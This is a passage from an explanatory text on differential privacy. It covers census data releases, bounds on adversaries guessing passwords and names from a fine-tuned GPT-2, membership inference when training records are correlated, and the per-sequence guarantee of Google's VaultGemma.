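The Bureau may not be able to protect its next census in the same way. In June 2026, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reported on a Trump administration order that stops the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to their statistics to protect privacy. The releases that could shrink include new redistricting data. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that the restrictions could also reduce what the Bureau publishes from the American Community Survey, which health researchers rely on. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, Bureau officials have conceded that the rule will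 prevent them from publishing some data.

A release without randomness can't satisfy differential privacy unless it ignores the data. If the Bureau publishes an exact count of a county's residents by race, a strong adversary, who knows the race of every other resident, can subtract them from the counts and learn the target's race. The trade-off curve then allows perfect detection with no false alarms, and the bound on the adversary's success is 100%.

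The Bureau can still merge categories, withhold small counts or publish fewer tables. These measures protect people only as long as adversaries lack the information to infer the hidden details from the published data. Kifer and colleagues warn that these protections can also fail when several releases that each look safe together reveal individual records, just as three equations can determine three unknowns when no single equation does.

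## Passwords and names in a fine-tuned language model

The credit card example had one secret, and all its possible values were equally likely. These assumptions usually don't hold when a company fine-tunes a language model on customer messages. Many people choose the same passwords, the words around a name make it easier to guess, and a thief would attack every customer at once. Swanberg and colleagues prove a bound for this situation and compare it with attacks on GPT-2.

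The baseline matters even more here than it did for random numbers. A language model can produce a customer's password without having been trained on it if the password is very common, such as 123456789. It can also infer a name from the surrounding text.

### Three secrets and their priors

Swanberg and colleagues compare three kinds of secret:

- *Random nine-digit strings.* All 10^9 values are equally likely.
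- *Numeric passwords.* The prior follows the shape of Zipf's law, in which a password's probability falls as a power of its popularity rank. A few favourites therefore account for a large share of users.
- *Names in emails from Enron*, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A table of common names would be a poor prior, because the right one depends on the rest of the email. Swanberg and colleagues use GPT-2 to estimate it, since a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text.

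Under pure ε-DP, the odds bound limits the advantage of a guess with prior p to

p(e^ε − 1) / (1 + p(e^ε − 1))

To keep the advantage at or below a, epsilon can therefore be at most ln(1 + a/((1 − a)·p)). Swanberg and colleagues report these limits for an advantage of 0.05:

| Secret | Prior of the guess | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit string | one in a billion | 17.8 |
| Name in an email | about 0.54% | 2.37 |
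| Commonest password | about 18.5% | 0.25 |

The priors for names and passwords come from solving the formula backwards. At the same risk level, epsilon can be 70 times larger for a random string than for the most common password. At ε = 1, the advantage bound for the most common password is 0.24, so an adversary's chance of guessing it could rise from 18.5% to as much as 38%. The baseline form of Fano's inequality gives a looser limit of 62%, using a mutual information cap of 0.46 nats, the smallest cap that holds for every mechanism with ε = 1.

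The bound of 38% applies only when the adversary guesses the most common password. At ε = 1, a guess of a password that one person in a million uses is right with probability at most 2.7 in a million. Most of the earlier bounds use the baseline, the prior of the best guess, so they give the same limit for common and rare passwords. An attack that correctly identified one-in-a-million passwords a third of the time would stay below the 38% limit, even though it would be a serious leak. Swanberg and colleagues credit Cohen and colleagues with this objection, and avoid it by using the prior of the guess the adversary actually makes.

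### A hundred customers at once

Suppose n customers have independent secrets, and the adversary sees the release and makes a guess about each customer. Let p_i be the prior probability that the guess about customer i is right, and let

β_i = e^ε·p_i / (1 − p_i + e^ε·p_i)

be the odds bound for that guess. The main theorem states that for every release and every number v,

Pr(at least v guesses are right | release) ≤ Pr(S₁ + … + S_n ≥ v)

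where the S_i are independent coin flips that come up 1 with probability β_i and 0 otherwise.

If 100 customers chose their passwords independently, an adversary who guesses the most common password for all of them before the release is right about 18 or 19 times on average. At ε = 1, each β_i is 0.38, so the average after the release is at most about 38. The theorem also guarantees that the chance of 47 or more correct guesses is below 5%, and the chance of 60 or more is under one in 100,000. A bound on the average alone would allow a mechanism that exposes all 100 customers 38% of the time.

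The proof reveals the customers' secrets one at a time.

1. Fix the release, which also fixes the guesses. Since the secrets are independent, learning the first i − 1 of them doesn't change the prior chance p_i that the next guess is right.
2. Whether that guess is right or wrong affects only customer i's record, because the later customers' secrets have the same distribution either way. The odds bound therefore applies, and the guess is right with probability at most β_i, whatever happened with the earlier customers.
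3. Replacing each guess in turn with a coin flip of probability β_i can only push the total up.

The theorem gives the same limit on the chance of guessing all 100 of Alvim and colleagues' yes-or-no answers, but it also covers an adversary who needs only 70 correct.

If a thief can try ten passwords per customer before the account locks, p_i is the combined prior probability of those ten. Near misses can also count as successes, as in the baseline form of Fano's inequality, provided total success is the number of customers for whom the attack worked.

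### The extra term for delta

DP-SGD doesn't satisfy pure ε-DP, so the theorem must allow for rare large leaks. Under (ε, δ)-DP, Swanberg and colleagues add n·δ to the right-hand side, because epsilon may not protect up to n·δ customers on average. At δ = 10^−5, this adds only 0.001 for 100 customers, but it adds 10 for a million, which makes the bound useless.

A sharper version adds α·n·δ. The number α measures how much each exposed customer can help the adversary reach the target v:

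α = the largest value of [Pr(S ≥ v − j) − Pr(S ≥ v)] / j over j = 1, …, n

where S is the sum of the coin flips. In the example with 100 passwords and v = 47, α is about 0.06. With a million customers and a target that the coin flips reach equally rarely, it is about 0.0006, because one more exposed customer makes little difference to a total of several hundred thousand. The extra term is then 0.006 instead of 10. This version computes every β_i from the best prior guess, so it works well for nearly uniform secrets. For very uneven ones, Swanberg and colleagues prefer the n·δ version, and estimate the β_i by running the mechanism repeatedly on fresh secrets.

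An analyst who knows the trade-off curve can choose any (ε, δ) pair on it. For one customer, the bound is then

success ≤ β(ε) + (1 − β(ε))·δ(ε)

at whichever ε makes the right-hand side smallest. Applied to Gaussian noise with ρ = 1, the value for the state-level census data, it improves on Kulynych and colleagues' general bound:

| Baseline | Kulynych and colleagues | Swanberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
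| 50% | 92% | 76% |
| 10% | 55% | 45% |
| 1% | 18% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The older bound in effect multiplies the baseline by e^ε, while the new one multiplies the odds by e^ε. The two are nearly the same for a small probability, which is why the improvement disappears in the last row. At a baseline of 50%, the new bound matches the specialised bound for yes-or-no attributes, but it also applies to other attributes. At a baseline of 90%, the specialised bound is better, at 90.9% compared with 95.2% for the new bound.

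### Two gaps between the bound and the attacks

To test the bound, Swanberg and colleagues planted 100 secrets in the text used to fine-tune GPT-2. They reduced the prior for each secret to ten possible tokens, which are much easier to guess from than a whole password. Even so, the attack recovered far fewer secrets than the bound allows.

This could mean that the bound is loose or that the attack is weak, so they also ran an idealised attack in which a simple sum replaces the language model. Each possible value of each customer's secret has its own coordinate. Each customer adds 1 to the coordinate of their true value, and the mechanism publishes all the coordinates with Gaussian noise. The adversary combines each customer's ten noisy numbers with the prior and picks the most probable value, which is the best possible attack on this sum. This setup corresponds to watching every intermediate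 model during DP-SGD when the gradients for all possible secrets are at right angles and so don't interfere with one another.

A calculation for random digits shows how large the difference between the bound and the idealised attack can be. Suppose 100 customers each have one secret digit, and the noise gives ε = 4 at δ = 10^−5:

| Method | Average number of digits guessed |
|---|---|
| Prior alone | 10 |
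| Idealised attack | 24 |
| Bound from the full Gaussian curve | at most 31 |
| Bound from the single (ε, δ) pair | at most 86 |

Most of this gap comes from describing Gaussian noise by a single pair of privacy parameters, and a better analysis removes it. The gap between the idealised attack and the attack on GPT-2 is harder to interpret. Some of it may be real protection, because real gradients overlap and an outsider normally sees only the finished model. The rest may disappear when someone invents a better attack.

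Swanberg and colleagues found a similar pattern with tables. They fitted a statistical model to the American Community Survey, drew 100 artificial people from it, and published noisy counts for combinations of three attributes at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5. An attacker who knew everyone's other attributes tried to recover each person's sex. Guessing from the prior alone was right for 56% of people and the attack was right for 65%, while the bound at 95% confidence was 84%. Without noise, the same method fully recovered the columns they tested, so it was weak only against private releases. When the attacker had to recover more than five columns at once, the release did not measurably help, although the bound still allowed some advantage.

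### When records depend on one another

The first step of the proof fails if the secrets are related. Suppose a company gives 100 new customers the same default password. Someone who learns one customer's password then knows the other 99, and a release about all of them draws on 100 records that contain the same secret. At ε = 0.1 per record, the odds on that password can change by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

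*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) studies membership inference when training records are dependent. Earlier experiments usually split a dataset at random into members, whose records train the model, and non-members. A real training set often comes from one hospital or one school, so its records resemble each other more than they resemble other people's records. In the extreme case where all n training records are identical, the probability ratio is limited only by e^(nε).

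One experiment used a clustering algorithm to divide 1994 US census records into two dissimilar groups. A neural network was trained on 10,000 people from one group to predict who earned more than $50,000, and 10,000 people from the other group served as non-members. The attacks came from earlier work and used no information about the clusters. One labels a person a member if the network's prediction error for them is low. For independent records, ε = 1 limits the advantage to 0.46, but the attacks achieved an advantage close to 1 at that epsilon and above.

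Clusters this different are artificial, so Humphries and colleagues also tried milder dependence. With the gender column deleted, a network trained only on women at ε = 0.01 leaked about as much as one trained without privacy protection on equal numbers of men and women. Training on heart patients from one of four hospitals also raised the attackers' success compared with training on a random mix of all four. The increase was smaller for a large set of Texas hospital records.

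Swanberg and colleagues write that the standard guarantee "inherently breaks down" when records are correlated. Humphries and colleagues are more careful, and stress that differential privacy itself still holds. Replacing one patient's record still changes the probability of any model by a factor of at most e^ε, but this does not imply a limit on how much an attacker can gain if they don't already know the other records. Such an attacker learns what the hospital's patients are like in general, much as the insurer learned about smokers, and then recognises one of them. A strong adversary would have known the general pattern in advance. If the hospital is an HIV clinic, learning that a patient's record is in the data reveals her diagnosis, even though differential privacy holds.

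### A prior that is too low

Every bound in the table of epsilons also depends on having the right prior. Suppose a company accepts the 0.54% estimate for names and trains with ε = 2.37, expecting an advantage of at most 0.05. An attacker who knows that the email came from an office of 20 people may start from a prior of 5%. The advantage bound is then 0.33, and the success rate can reach 36%.

GPT-2 is also an old and rather weak model. A newer one would probably predict names from context better, which would raise the prior and lower the largest epsilon the company could use. In the experiment with survey tables, Swanberg and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing the people from a known statistical model, so the prior was correct by construction. A company with real customers can't do this and would have to estimate the prior of the best-informed attacker it worries about.

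### One text sequence or one person

The theorem is stated in terms of customers, but the mechanism determines the unit of protection. If the mechanism protects single messages, a customer who sends the same password in ten messages has a much weaker guarantee, because the password is spread over ten units.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, from scratch with DP-SGD and released it in September 2025. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training pipeline splits long documents across several sequences and packs short ones together. It can also sample the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. If a sequence appears twice, the guarantee treats the copies as separate units.

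The epsilon is defined by comparing training with a sequence to training with that sequence's contribution set to zero. Swanberg and colleagues' theorem requires an epsilon defined for replacing one record with another, so an analyst would have to double it from 2 to 4.

For a single secret, the analyst can avoid the doubling by comparing the model with one trained without any of the sequences that contain the secret, as for the credit card number. If k sequences contain it, success is at most e^(kε) times the baseline, plus a delta that grows with k in the way described for repeated phone numbers. For VaultGemma this gives:

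| Sequences containing the secret | Random nine-digit number | Name with a 0.54% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 in a billion | 4% |
| 2 | 56 in a billion | 29% |
| 3 | 410 in a billion | 100% |
| 7 | 0.12% | 100% |
| 10 | 49% | 100% |

A random number is still well protected if the pipeline samples its document seven times, provided each copy fits into one sequence, but the name loses its guarantee after three samplings. Someone whose phone number appears on a personal page, in a club newsletter and in a dozen forum posts has no useful guarantee, even though the model's epsilon is still 2.

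In Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. They add that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where the data clearly belong to particular users. Web pages rarely belong clearly to particular users.

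Google also tested the model for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. The model produced no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some. This is good evidence about verbatim copying, but the test would miss a phone number that the model had learned from many pages and repeated in a different sentence.

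Protecting a larger unit requires more noise for the same epsilon, and protecting sequences already noticeably reduces VaultGemma's performance. It scores 46% on SIQA, a test about social situations, compared with 49% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scores 11% compared with 40%. The two models also differ in other ways, but a large loss on trivia is expected because DP-SGD treats an obscure public fact the same as a private one if both appear in only a few sequences.

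A year after VaultGemma's release, researchers were still using it as their example of a privately pretrained model. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scores how factual its answers are. On science topics, VaultGemma averages 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2.

Newer work on fine-tuning has the same difficulty with privacy units. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a guarantee for each training prompt. The paper acknowledges that this protects individual prompts rather than people, and that a person's protection weakens with each additional prompt they contribute. For confidential problems, it recommends accounting by user, which *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*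 (2024) applies to fine-tuning.

Even user-level protection covers only what a person wrote. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that this protection works when someone's secrets appear only in their own text, as with a search history, but a community may share a secret. If ten colleagues each mention the same person's illness in their emails, the secret is spread across ten users' data, and the person who is ill may not be one of those users.
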